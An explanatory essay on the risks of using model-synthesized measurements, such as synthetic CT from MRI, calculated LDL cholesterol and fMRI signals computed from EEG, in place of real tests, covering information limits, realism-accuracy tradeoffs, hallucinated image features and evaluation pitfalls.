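# Risks of using synthesized measurements as stand-ins for real observations

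## What a synthesized measurement is and why it is used

A synthesized measurement is a computer model's output presented as the result of a test that nobody performed. A common medical example comes from radiotherapy, the treatment of tumors with radiation. An MRI scan shows the soft tissue in and around the tumor clearly, but it does not record how strongly tissue weakens radiation, which staff need to know to calculate how much each part of the body will absorb. A CT scan does record this, because it uses X-rays, so hospitals have usually taken both. In the newer procedure, a model turns the MRI scan into an image that looks like a CT scan of the same patient, and staff plan the treatment on that image instead of taking a CT scan.

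This arrangement has four parts. The MRI scan is the source measurement, the real data that goes into the model. The model is the synthesizer. The CT scan the patient did not have is the target measurement, the real test that the output stands in for. The treatment plan is the downstream decision. A downstream decision can also be a diagnosis, a scientific conclusion, or the output of another model that takes the synthesized measurement as input.

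To build a synthesizer, developers start with people who had both tests. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Medical Imaging Synthesis using Deep Learning and its Clinical Applications*, describe an early and much-copied case, in which a neural network trained on matched pairs of two-dimensional MRI and CT slices. The network receives an MRI slice and produces a guess at the CT slice. A program then compares the guess with the patient's real CT, point by point, and averages the size of the differences:

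mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |real CT value − synthetic CT value|, summed over the n points of the image.

The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce this average, moves to another pair, and repeats the process many times. After training, the numbers stay fixed. The synthesizer can then produce a synthetic CT from a new patient's MRI scan within seconds, but there is no real CT to compare it with. All the synthesizer's information about how the two kinds of scan are related comes from the patients in the training set.

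Many developers add a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell real CT images from synthetic ones, while the synthesizer is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Blurry images are easier to identify as synthetic, so the outputs become sharp. A little under half of the 111 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed used this design. Because developers train directly for a realistic look, it is poor evidence that an image shows the patient accurately. A sharp image can still contain a hallucination, a feature that looks real but is absent in the patient.

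### Three uses

Doctors use a synthesized measurement in place of a test the patient did not have. The radiotherapy case is one example, and regulators have already cleared products for it. An error can directly harm the patient through a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose.

Laboratory scientists use similar models in place of experiments. A biologist may want to know how switching off one gene changes the activity of thousands of others in a cell. A model built from earlier experiments predicts the answer, and she uses the prediction instead of measuring the change. Errors here cause slower and less visible harm, such as a false finding entering the literature or a company pursuing the wrong drug target.

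Developers also generate artificial patient records to train or test other models. These records describe no actual person, so they can be judged only as a collection, by whether they resemble a real population. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 artificial records generated from ten Native American patients. All the information about that population still comes from ten people. The paper calls unwarranted confidence in models trained on such data "synthetic trust". It discusses records in table form, but the same limit applies to a synthesizer. If its developers add artificial scan pairs to a small set of real ones, the extra pairs add no observations of rare anatomy.

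### Why anyone would skip the real test

The most obvious reasons to use synthesized measurements are to save money and staff time. Another is to avoid exposing patients to X-rays from a CT scan. Spadea, Maspero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep learning-based synthetic-CT generation in radiotherapy and PET* that this exposure matters most for children and for patients who need repeated planning scans.

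Spadea and colleagues also give accuracy as a reason to use synthetic CT. When a hospital takes both a CT and an MRI scan, someone has to align them, and the patient never lies in quite the same position twice. The remaining mismatch becomes a systematic error throughout treatment. A synthetic CT has the same geometry as the MRI scan it came from, so it avoids this error. Whether it is more accurate overall depends on how large the synthesizer's own errors are, and a comparison that treats the two-scan procedure as error-free will be biased against the synthesizer.

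Another reason to synthesize a measurement is to avoid contrast agents, which staff inject so that blood vessels or tumors stand out on a scan. Some patients react badly to these agents or have kidneys too weak to clear them. Synthesis is also used because some measurements are harder to obtain than others. Functional MRI (fMRI), which follows changes in blood oxygen across the brain, needs a heavy magnet in a shielded room. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals from the scalp, but with a kit that a technician can carry to a bedside.

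Synthesized measurements are most appealing when the real test is impossible. A patient with certain metal implants cannot enter an MRI scanner, and nobody can now take the scan that a patient should have had five years ago. Synthesized results are also hardest to check in these cases, because a doctor who doubts one cannot order the real test, as they could if cost were the only obstacle.

### The objection that every instrument computes

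Software also produces ordinary medical scans. A CT scanner's detectors record how much of each X-ray beam gets through the body from many angles, and software works out a map of the tissue that would account for those readings. An MRI scanner picks up radio signals, which software turns into a picture. Positron emission tomography (PET), which locates a radioactive tracer in the body, also needs a correction because tissue absorbs part of the tracer's radiation before it reaches the detectors. Software makes this correction, usually with the help of a CT scan. Combined PET/MRI machines do not provide that scan. Spadea and colleagues describe synthetic CT as a way to fill the gap, which makes the PET image a real measurement corrected with a synthesized one.

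Philosophers of measurement largely accept the premise of this objection. Eran Tal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, separates an instrument's indications, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams, give or take one. Inferring the outcome from the indications always requires a model of the measuring process. Even a length read off a metal rod has to be corrected for the rod's expansion in the heat, using a theoretical equation.

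A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather over the whole globe, which scientists make by combining scattered observations with a forecasting model. Many researchers treat reanalyses as observations, but others warn against this. In *Reanalyses and Observations*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2016) examined the supposed differences between the two. Both rest on inference, since meteorologists also correct rain gauge readings for wind and often calculate humidity from two temperatures and a pressure. Reanalyses rely on forecasts and fill gaps in the observations, but she held that neither feature in itself makes a result inaccurate. Some temperature datasets that are generally called observational also fill gaps, by interpolating between distant stations.

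The difference she took seriously was calibration. A thermometer's maker checks the instrument against accurate standards and tells the buyer how far off a reading may be. There is generally no accurate picture of the full atmosphere to check a reanalysis against, and many reanalysis datasets give a single best estimate at each point with no statement of uncertainty.

Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, agreed with almost all of this but still thought it unwise to treat the kinds of data as differing only in degree. They compared a direct measurement to a fossil and a reanalysis to a computer animation of the dinosaur. In the studies they collected, reanalyses detected only about half of the observed polar lows, which are small, hurricane-like storms of the far north, and missed the smaller ones in particular. Reanalyses also overestimated weak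 winds over the sea and underestimated strong ones. One would expect such errors from a method that leans toward typical values where observations are sparse.

### What the output responds to

Measurements and other results can both involve models, so a better test is whether the output responds to the quantity in this patient or mostly reflects what is usual in other patients. This test draws on ideas in Tal's article. Tal reports one account on which an ammeter is reliable because its needle would have pointed elsewhere if the current had been different. Similarly, the psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a psychological test is valid only if variations in the attribute cause variations in the result. Tal also describes a requirement that outcomes agree across different instruments and models, so that one can attribute them to the object rather than to an artifact of the method.

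A synthesizer g takes a source measurement x and produces g(x) as a stand-in for the target quantity y. Two patients with the same x get the same output, however much their values of y differ. Some synthesizers add random variation, but this variation carries no information about y. The output therefore contains no more information about a patient's y than x does. When a synthesizer generates a CT from an MRI scan, the CT features that the MRI determines reflect that patient. The synthesizer fills in the rest from patterns it learned from its training patients.

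A synthesizer can have high accuracy even when its images provide no information about the condition of interest. Suppose that one patient in 100 has a certain bone defect and that the source scan shows no trace of it. A synthesizer that draws normal bone for every patient is right 99 times in 100. Tal reports Ludwik Finkelstein's measure of how much information a reading provides about a state of the object, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability given the reading to its probability beforehand. Here the probability of a defect is 1 in 100 both before and after anyone looks at the image, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the image provides no information about the defect.

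The strictest criterion for whether a synthetic CT counts as a measurement comes from Giordani and Mari (2026), in *Measurement and simulation*. They hold that computation alone is never measurement, because measurement needs physical contact between an instrument and the object. Computation can still form part of an indirect measurement, as when someone works out a bar's volume from its length and diameter, but the calculation must follow from the definition of the quantity or from a theory. A synthetic CT meets the first condition, since the MRI scanner interacted with the patient, but it less clearly meets the second. The formula for volume holds for any cylindrical bar, including one that nobody has seen before, whereas a synthesizer applies regularities from a particular set of past patients.

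Their framework also helps distinguish synthesized measurements of things that exist from those of events that never happened. They argue that one cannot measure what does not exist, so they do not count forecasts as measurements. A synthetic CT concerns bone that is there, but a synthesized contrast scan shows how tissue would have taken up an agent that nobody injected, and a predicted experiment shows how cells would have reacted to a treatment they never received. The last two answer "what if" questions, even when they look exactly like records of real events.

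Synthesized measurements can still be useful. Parker (2022), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, calls simulation results higher-order evidence: they are evidence that someone has collected other evidence bearing on the question. This description fits synthesizers well. A synthetic CT adds no observation of the patient beyond the MRI scan, but it draws on thousands of past scan pairs that a doctor cannot remember, so she may learn something from it that she could not have worked out herself. It would be a mistake, though, to count the MRI scan and the synthetic CT as two independent tests that agree.

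### An older case: calculated LDL cholesterol

Medicine has relied on a computed result of this kind for half a century. LDL cholesterol is the cholesterol carried by low-density lipoprotein particles, and doctors use it to judge the risk of heart disease and to set treatment. The reference method separates the particles in an ultracentrifuge, which is too laborious for routine work. Most laboratories have instead used a formula that William Friedewald and his colleagues published in 1972. Wolska, Mansourian and colleagues (2026), in *New Methods for Calculating LDL-Cholesterol and Related Biomarkers*, set out how it works. In a fasting patient, nearly all the cholesterol in the blood travels on LDL, HDL (high-density) or VLDL (very-low-density) particles. The laboratory measures the total and the HDL part, and subtracts an estimate of the VLDL part. In milligrams per deciliter:

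LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − triglycerides / 5

The total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides (another blood fat) are measured in this patient's blood, but the 5 comes from other people, whose VLDL particles carried about five times as much triglyceride as cholesterol. The formula still passes the test, but it gives wrong results when the 5 doesn't fit the patient. Some patients with high triglycerides have VLDL particles unusually rich in triglyceride, so the formula subtracts too much and the LDL result is too low. In familial dysbetalipoproteinemia, an inherited disorder, VLDL particles carry extra cholesterol, so the formula subtracts too little and the result is too high.

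For a patient with total cholesterol of 170, HDL of 45 and triglycerides of 300, the Friedewald formula estimates LDL as 170 − 45 − 300/5 = 65. If this patient's true ratio of triglycerides to VLDL cholesterol is 6 rather than 5, VLDL is 50 and LDL is 75. An error of 10 would hardly matter at an LDL of 190, but here it puts the estimate below 70, a common treatment threshold for high-risk patients. Wolska and colleagues report that as many as a third of people with a Friedewald result under 70 have a falsely low value, by up to 30. This leads to undertreatment. The formula had not changed since 1972, but new drugs had pushed many more patients into the range where the assumed ratio is the main source of error.

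Later equations come closer to what a synthesizer does. The Martin-Hopkins equation of 2013 replaces the 5 with a number from a 180-cell table, which its developers derived from data on more than a million patients. It is more accurate than Friedewald's, but it was fitted to a faster centrifuge method that tends to read LDL too high, so the equation has the same bias. The Sampson-NIH equation of 2020 was fitted to the reference method, but with few samples under 70, and was less reliable in that range. Its 2025 revision drew on 34,023 results, including 9,605 from a trial of a powerful cholesterol-lowering drug. In a follow-up study, the revision outperformed three laboratory assays that measure LDL directly, at the thresholds of 55 and 70, so a computed value can be better than a measured one. But the developers of both Sampson-NIH versions excluded patients with familial dysbetalipoproteinemia,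 so the accuracy figures may not hold for them.

Calculated LDL cholesterol became accepted under conditions that synthesized measurements do not automatically meet. The Friedewald formula has an identifiable term based on other patients' data, so people can work out which patients it will fail for. Laboratories stop reporting the result when triglycerides exceed 400 mg/dL, and a reference method exists to settle disputes. In a synthetic CT, the information from other patients is spread across the network's internal values rather than confined to one term, and its share varies from point to point in the image. An edge determined by the patient's MRI scan can therefore appear beside a region filled in from other patients' data, in the same shades of gray.

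## What a synthesizer can recover and what it must fill in

However much a synthesizer has learned from past patients, its output contains no more information about a new patient's target than the source measurement does. Information theory expresses this limit as the data processing inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for any chain in which a program processes a measurement without further access to the thing measured. With x, y and g(x) again standing for the source, the target and the output:

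I(y; g(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated.

The limit rises only if the synthesizer gets another real input, such as an earlier scan or a blood test. The output can then contain as much information as all the inputs combined. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) similarly concludes that artificial training data can help only if something from outside the original data adds information.

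### Why an output can still be useful

Engineers often clean up or convert images before classifying them, even though this processing adds no information. To explain why, Turgeman and Tirer first prove that an ideal classifier, one that knows all the relevant probabilities exactly, never gains from processing. They then study a classifier that learns from a limited number of examples by averaging those in each class and assigning a new case to the nearer average. When many numbers describe each case and examples are few, those averages are unreliable. A processing step that discards uninformative numbers makes the averages more reliable, so the classifier makes fewer errors.

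For two classes whose centers lie four standard deviations apart, with 1,000 numbers per case and 100 training examples per class, their formula gives the classifier an error rate of about 9.2% on new cases. A suitable reduction to 100 numbers per case lowers that to about 3.0%. The ideal classifier's error rate is 2.3% with or without the reduction, and no processing can lower it.

Doctors and existing software also fail to use much of the information in raw data. A radiologist who has read CT scans for twenty years may see little in an MRI scan of bone, and radiotherapy software needs CT values to calculate a dose. A synthesizer can put information into a form they can use. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computed contrast-enhanced breast MRI scans from scans without contrast. A program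 that outlines tumors scored 0.49 on the original scans and 0.60 on the synthesized ones, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline. The information behind this gain was already in the original scans, so a better program might have found it there.

A real target measurement can still do better than a synthesized one. When *VS-DDPM* (2026) supplied one missing type of scan to an outlining program, the overlap was 4.5% lower than with a full set of real scans. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but both results are what we would expect from the inequality.

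### Averaging or sampling

Most source measurements are compatible with a range of possible targets, so developers must choose what the synthesizer outputs. They have two main ways to do this.

One option is to output the conditional mean, the average of all the targets compatible with the source. Training on squared error pushes a model toward this average because it minimizes the expected squared error. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, explain that the results look blurred because the average of several valid images is often not a valid image. If a lesion is equally likely to be in either of two places, the conditional mean has a half-strength lesion in both. Training on absolute error, as in the MRI-to-CT example, favors the median instead. At any point where a lesion is less than 50% likely, the median is normal tissue, so the lesion disappears.

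Choosing the single most likely image avoids blur but creates a different distortion. Blau and Michaeli added heavy noise to a set of images, only about one in eleven of them blank and the rest handwritten digits, and then tried to recover the originals. As the noise increased, the most likely answer was more and more often a blank, because the blanks were all identical while the digits all differed.

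The other main choice is to draw a sample, which means picking one of the compatible targets at random according to its probability. Diffusion models do this by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, guided by the source measurement. Flow models learn a path from random noise to a plausible target. The result has the texture of a real scan, but any detail the source doesn't determine is random. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, point out that whether an error seems real depends on the person or program using the output, and that an output can be fully consistent with its source and still contain hallucinations in features unrelated to that source.

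A sampler can also produce the conditional mean. *Learning Neurovascular Codes for EEG-to-fMRI Synthesis* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model to draw many possible fMRI responses to the same 16 seconds of EEG, then averages them. Drawing more samples makes the average steadier but does not narrow the range of responses the EEG allows.

### A worked example

Suppose a test result y is normally distributed, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a doctor acts when y is above 2. A synthesizer estimates y from another measurement, and its conditional mean m has a correlation of 0.42 with the true y.

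1. A normal variable exceeds 2 standard deviations with probability 0.02275, so about 2.3% of patients truly need action.
2. The errors y − m are uncorrelated with m, which makes the covariance of m and y equal to the variance of m. The correlation is therefore the standard deviation of m divided by that of y, so m has a standard deviation of 0.42.
3. For m, the threshold lies 2 / 0.42 = 4.76 standard deviations above the mean. About one patient in a million gets an alarm.
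4. The source leaves a variance of 1 − 0.42² = 0.8236 unexplained. A sampler adds random variation of that size to m. Its output s then has a variance of 1, like y, and exceeds 2 in 2.3% of patients.
5. The random part of s has nothing to do with the patient, so s and y have only m in common. Their correlation is 0.42² = 0.176.
6. For two normal variables with that correlation, the probability that both exceed 2 is 0.00124. If they were unrelated it would be 0.02275² = 0.00052.
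7. The share of alarms that are true is 0.00124 / 0.02275 = 0.054, or about 1 in 18.

The sampler raises alarms at the right rate, but mostly for the wrong patients. Among 100,000 patients, 2,275 truly exceed the threshold and about 2,275 get an alarm, but only 124 are in both groups. An auditor who compared only the two rates would miss these errors.

A third option is to divide m by 0.42. This spreads the outputs as widely as the true values without adding randomness, and it amounts to lowering the alarm threshold for m from 2 to 0.84.

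| Output | Alarms per 100,000 | True alarms | Mean squared error | Information about y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Conditional mean, m | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Random sample, s | 2,275 | 124 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled mean, m / 0.42 | 2,275 | 313 | 1.16 | 0.14 |

The random sample has a larger error than giving every patient the population average, and it throws away most of the little information the source had. Rescaling keeps that information, and about 1 in 7 of its alarms is true. But the rescaled numbers are exaggerated. A patient with an output of 2 has an expected value of only 0.84. The conditional mean gives the most accurate numbers, and it can support useful decisions if the doctor knows to move the threshold, but a doctor who applies the real test's usual threshold will miss almost every patient who should be flagged.

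### Realism against accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict between low distortion and realism is general. They define distortion as the average difference between an output and the true image, and they measure realism by how much the outputs as a whole differ statistically from real images. If d is that statistical difference on a scale from 0 to 1, the best possible judge of whether an image is real succeeds with probability ½ + ½d, so at d = 0 the judge can only guess.

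For any given level of distortion, a model's output can be only so realistic. Blau and Michaeli show that a model at this limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, and vice versa. This holds for any measure of distortion, so a better similarity metric does not remove the tradeoff. When a model at the limit is already very accurate, a small further gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism. Models that have not reached the limit can still improve in both, so a newer synthesizer may well be more realistic and more accurate than an older one.

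They also calculated that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error. Drawing samples reaches this limit, with an error of 1.65 against a minimum of 0.82 in the example above. The rescaled mean is just as realistic by their definition but has an error of only 1.16, so the error does not always have to double. Among 16 programs for enlarging photographs, the most realistic had typical errors nearly √2 times those of the most accurate, or almost twice the squared error. Developers who train with a discriminator choose a point along the boundary by setting the discriminator's weight.

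*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard of realism by comparing outputs with real images that share the same source measurement. The rescaled mean fails this standard because it gives every patient with the same measurement the same value. The paper proves that perfect realism under this standard requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem, and that the conflict between realism and low uncertainty worsens as images contain more data.

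### Accuracy against stability

Other mathematical results concern single patients rather than averages. If two patients have almost identical source measurements but only the first has a small lesion in the target, any single output for both must differ from at least one target by at least half the distance between the two targets. A synthesizer that reproduces the first patient's lesion perfectly will also give the second patient a lesion, unless its output changes abruptly with a tiny change in the source. In that case, ordinary measurement noise can make a lesion appear or vanish.

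Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, developed this argument for software that reconstructs images from incomplete scanner data. The kernel is the set of changes to an image that do not affect the scanner's data. They found that ordinary training tends to produce networks that ignore it. When they added a bird and a logo to a picture, a network trained on pictures made of ellipses erased both and distorted a nearby ellipse. Another network, built for MRI, produced a false dark area after purely random noise was added.

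*The Troublesome Kernel*, the version that SIAM Review later accepted, contains several "no free lunch" theorems. A method that is too accurate on one image can wrongly transfer a detail from it to another. A method that is too accurate on two or more images may hallucinate or become unstable. When these failures occur, they are not rare, and standard training may encourage them.

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to methods that give several answers, including diffusion models. They prove that if a method's outputs are realistic, fit the source data and vary little from run to run, it must hallucinate some details, of any size up to half the largest difference between targets compatible with the same source. Only a better measurement, not a better network, can prevent this. They also prove that when an output fits the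 source data, the measurement can barely detect any hallucinated details, so checking the output against its source will not expose them.

Translation from MRI to CT does not match this setup exactly, because no formula computes an MRI scan from a CT. But the argument about the two patients does not need such a formula, and Iagaru and colleagues' method can estimate the range of compatible targets from matched pairs of measurements. The size of that range for a given pair of tests remains uncertain. A finite dataset can only underestimate it, since the pair of patients that would show its full extent may not be in the data.

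### When the training mix added or removed tumors

Even when the source contains the needed information, a synthesizer can ignore it, as an early experiment showed. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, converted one type of brain MRI image, FLAIR, into another, T1. They used 1,700 slices from a simulated dataset, half of them with tumors, and kept 300 for testing. They trained three kinds of model, each at 11 proportions of tumor images from 0% to 100%, for a total of 33 models.

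The CycleGAN, a model that learns from unmatched collections of images using a discriminator, changed the most. Half of its FLAIR training images were always healthy, and only the mix of T1 images varied. When all the T1 images were healthy, it removed tumors, and when all of them had tumors, it added tumors to healthy brains. In both cases it met its training goal of making its outputs resemble the T1 collection. A second model, which also used a discriminator but learned from matched pairs, was steadier, though its errors still varied with the mix.

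The third model only minimized the absolute error at each point, and the training mix affected it least. It failed when its training images contained no tumors. When trained only on tumor images, it could still translate healthy brains, probably because every tumor image also contains healthy tissue.

The experiment was a deliberately extreme case, and an automatic classifier that was only 80% accurate decided which outputs contained tumors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, comparison with the matched T1 images clearly showed that individual tumors had been added or removed. The paper advises against giving such translated images to doctors for diagnosis but accepts their use as extra training data.

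### What diffusion and flow models changed

Diffusion models have since displaced much of this earlier technology, and their outputs look better but are not necessarily more accurate. In *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model and compared running the full sequence of steps to draw a sample with stopping at the first prediction, which approximates the conditional mean. Across four datasets, three of brain MRI and one of pelvic MRI and CT, sampling brought no systematic benefit.

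Much of the added realism turned out to be imitation scanner noise. Rassmann and colleagues show how this affects the error. If the real scan contains noise with variance σ² and the synthesizer adds its own with variance τ², then:

mean squared error = error in the underlying image + σ² + τ²

The two noises are unrelated, so they cannot cancel. Averaging many samples removes τ² and returns the output to something like the conditional mean.

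Their synthetic images were conditional means, and in several later analyses they worked as well as real images or better. This is probably because different MRI scans of one brain share most of their anatomy, which leaves little to fill in apart from noise. The choice between averaging and sampling matters much more when the source contains little information about the target, as with EEG and fMRI.

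Some developers are moving away from random sampling. Joshi and colleagues chose a model that gives one repeatable output, partly because random texture would vary between time points for no physiological reason. Many models run faster by first compressing the image and working on the compressed version, but this can lose detail. Joshi and colleagues found that shrinking the image eightfold in each direction discarded fine blood vessels, so they shrank it only fourfold. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, tested 27 systems that use such compression for lung CT and 24 for chest X-rays. The most faithful compression did not lead to the most realistic images in either group. These systems generated images of imaginary patients, so the results apply to realism, not to accuracy for a particular person.

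### Conditions for failure

**Weak dependence.** The less information the source contains about the target, the more the synthesizer has to fill in. In the worked example, 5% of the sampler's alarms were true at a correlation of 0.42. That would rise to 17% at 0.7 and to only 44% at 0.9. Granstedt and colleagues advise against generating CT from PET scans, because the two record such different physics that training data cannot supply a unique match between them. A high average correlation is only partly reassuring, since the average can include both organs that the source predicts well and a lesion that it barely shows.

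**Rare findings.** If a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000 and a faint sign in the source is ten times as common among the sick, a patient with the sign still has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. A synthesizer that outputs the conditional mean will show a lesion at 1% of its normal strength, too faint to see. One that samples will draw a full-strength lesion for 1 in 100 of these patients, and 99% of the patients given a lesion will be healthy. Rare diseases also have few training examples, so a real synthesizer will usually do worse than this calculation suggests.

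**Distribution shift.** A synthesizer fills gaps based on what was plausible among its training patients. If 2% of them had a certain abnormality and a hospital then uses the synthesizer in a specialist clinic where 20% do, it will still fill in ambiguous parts of the source as if the rate were 2%. Granstedt and colleagues say that hallucinations must be expected when a disease was absent from training, which agrees with the 2018 result for models that had seen no tumors.

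**Decisions that depend on small details.** A lesion 10 points wide and 10 points high covers 0.04% of a slice with 512 × 512 points. If a synthesizer erases it and is wrong by 100 units at each of those points, the mean absolute error for the slice rises by only 0.04 units. This error may hardly change a dose calculation that adds up tissue along a beam, but it could make a diagnosis based on the same image wrong. *HalluGen* (2025) reports high disagreement among experts who label hallucinations in restored images. Granstedt and colleagues distinguish benign hallucinations from those that affect the task, but warn that a benign one can become harmful if someone later uses the image for another decision.

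## Brain-scanner signals computed from EEG

EEG and fMRI both respond to nerve cell activity, but they record such different effects of it that an EEG contains only a little information about the fMRI signal. A synthesizer that computes fMRI from EEG therefore has to fill in most of that signal.

An EEG electrode picks up the voltage that large groups of nerve cells produce when they are active together. The recording tracks changes within milliseconds, but the currents spread through the brain, skull and scalp before they reach the electrodes, so each electrode records a mixture of signals from many places. An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygenation rather than nerve signals. Active tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner records the resulting change at points a few millimeters apart throughout the brain, including deep structures that contribute little to an EEG.

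The blood response is also slow. In *Time-varying EEG spectral power predicts evoked and spontaneous fMRI motor brain activity*, Mehta, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found that signals from the brain's movement areas matched best when they compared each fMRI value with the EEG from about six seconds earlier. A synthesizer therefore needs a stretch of past EEG, such as the 10 seconds used in *Neural networks and foundation models* (2025). Developers usually assume one fixed delay, but *Modeling Spatiotemporal Neural Frames for High Resolution Brain Dynamic* (2026) points out that the delay differs between brain regions and changes over time.

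One EEG pattern can correspond to many fMRI patterns, partly because different arrangements of active cells can produce nearly the same voltages at the scalp. Two active patches on facing walls of a fold in the brain's surface can even cancel out each other's scalp voltages, although both draw in blood. The same nerve activity also produces different blood responses in different people.

### How NVCode works

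NVCode, the flow model that Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, produces its output in six steps.

1. The input is 16 seconds of EEG from 26 electrodes, ending just before the scanner records one fMRI image of the brain, called a volume. The scanners recorded a volume about every two seconds.
2. The target is seven numbers for that volume. Six are signals from single regions: the cuneus, Heschl's gyrus, the middle frontal gyrus, the precuneus, the putamen and the thalamus. The seventh is the global signal, an average over the whole brain.
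3. Seven networks, called encoders, each learn to predict one of these numbers by minimizing squared error. The developers then discard the predictions and keep 200 intermediate values from each encoder.
4. A smaller network condenses these 1,400 values into a shared code of 512 numbers.
5. The flow model starts from seven random numbers and changes them in 100 small steps into a plausible set of fMRI values, guided by the code.
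6. The program repeats step 5 from 50 random starts and averages the results.

To train the flow model, the developers take seven random numbers z₀ and the seven real fMRI values z₁, and mix them:

z = (1 − t) × z₀ + t × z₁, with t between 0 and 1

The model takes the mixture z, the value of t and the code as input, and learns to predict the difference z₁ − z₀, which gives the direction to move at each step. Because the model receives all seven current values at once, it can also learn which regions tend to rise and fall together.

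The spread of the 50 separate results shows how much uncertainty about the signals remains when only the EEG is known. Sun and colleagues used the results to compute a range for each signal, aiming for all seven real values to fall within their ranges 90% of the time. For people whose data were not used to train the model, this happened 90.39% of the time. NVCode's uncertainty estimates are therefore accurate on average, though the uncertainty is large.

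### What the correlations mean

Sun and colleagues tested NVCode on eight public datasets of simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings, with 189 usable scans and 61,646 pairs of an EEG window and an fMRI volume. The average correlation between the synthesized and real signals was 0.480 for people whose data the model had trained on and 0.423 for new people. When they trained on all eight datasets together, NVCode reached 0.431 for new people. Two earlier models scored lower in the same test. The model from *NeuroBOLT*, which needs separate training for each brain region, reached 0.302. The model from *UnEBOLT* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which covers the whole brain, reached 0.403.

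The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one signal that a straight-line fit to the other can explain:

- known participants: 0.480² = 0.230, or 23%
- new participants: 0.423² = 0.179, or 18%

About 82% of the variation in a new person's signal therefore remains unexplained. The typical error for a single value is √(1 − 0.179) = 0.906 times the error from always guessing that person's average, an improvement of about 9%. Even this improvement requires correcting the output's scale, because an output whose swings are half the real size would have the same correlation. These figures are approximate, since 0.423 is an average of many correlations. That average is almost the same as the correlation in the earlier worked example, where the conditional mean missed nearly every patient above the threshold.

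The score for known participants is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues trained on the first 80% of each scan, used the next 10% to choose the best version of the model, skipped about 20 seconds and tested on the rest. In the dataset with six-minute scans, this left only eight volumes, or 16 seconds, for testing. A correlation over eight slowly changing values is weak evidence about one person, although chance errors partly cancel in an average over many scans. Oddly, NVCode reproduced the correlations between brain regions better for new participants, with an average error of 0.135, than for known ones, with 0.280. The short tests may explain this, because correlations computed from a few seconds of real fMRI are themselves unreliable, and even a very good synthesizer could not match them closely.

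The test on new people used longer recordings, but these people came from the same datasets as the training participants, so the test did not evaluate NVCode on an unfamiliar scanner or task. Its accuracy also varied between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points, and in a sleep dataset the correlation for the precuneus in new people averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.400 between runs.

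The seven signals are also far less detailed than a brain scan. A typical fMRI volume in this field has 30 × 64 × 64 = 122,880 points, and NVCode cannot show where within a region activity occurred. *Mind the State* describes a model that outputs the whole brain, using a decoder that had already learned spatial patterns from other fMRI data. Its images are more detailed, but the extra detail comes largely from those earlier scans.

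### Ruling out chance

An fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighboring values are nearly the same and a long recording contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. If two unrelated signals each have a correlation of a and b between one value and the next, and this dependence fades steadily with time, then n pairs of values are worth about:

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

For a = b = 0.9, 300 volumes are equivalent to 300 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about 31, independent pairs. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 if all 300 values were treated as independent. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.2 would look highly significant, even though unrelated signals often produce one that large.

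A null model shows how well a method scores when there is no real relationship to find. Mehta and colleagues built one for each of their 15 healthy volunteers, who had EEG and fMRI recorded together in two sessions about two weeks apart. The volunteers did two versions of a task in which they imagined rowing with one arm, and also lay at rest. For each person and condition, the researchers trained a linear model on one session, tested it on the other, and then swapped the sessions, giving 30 models per condition.

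Each model had 11,160 possible coefficients (31 electrodes × 40 frequencies × 9 time delays) but only 804 time points in a task session to train on, so it could easily fit accidental patterns. Mehta and colleagues limited this by forcing most coefficients to zero and testing on the other day's data. They then created 100 surrogates for each real fMRI signal. These had nearly the same range of values and the same mix of slow and fast changes, but their timing was scrambled so that the EEG could not truly predict them. They repeated the training and testing with every surrogate and counted how often a surrogate scored at least as well as the real signal.

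| What the model had to predict | Significant models, out of 30 | Volunteers with at least one, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the task, arrow cue only | 22 | 13 |
| Response to the task, with rowing avatar | 21 | 13 |
| Changes between trials, arrow cue only | 18 | 11 |
| Changes between trials, with rowing avatar | 12 | 7 |
| Activity at rest | 13 | 7 |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should make only one or two of 30 models significant, so EEG predicts some fMRI activity, even at rest. But eight of the 15 volunteers had no significant model at rest, and two had almost none in any condition. A significant model's predictions can also be weak, because the test only shows that they are better than chance.

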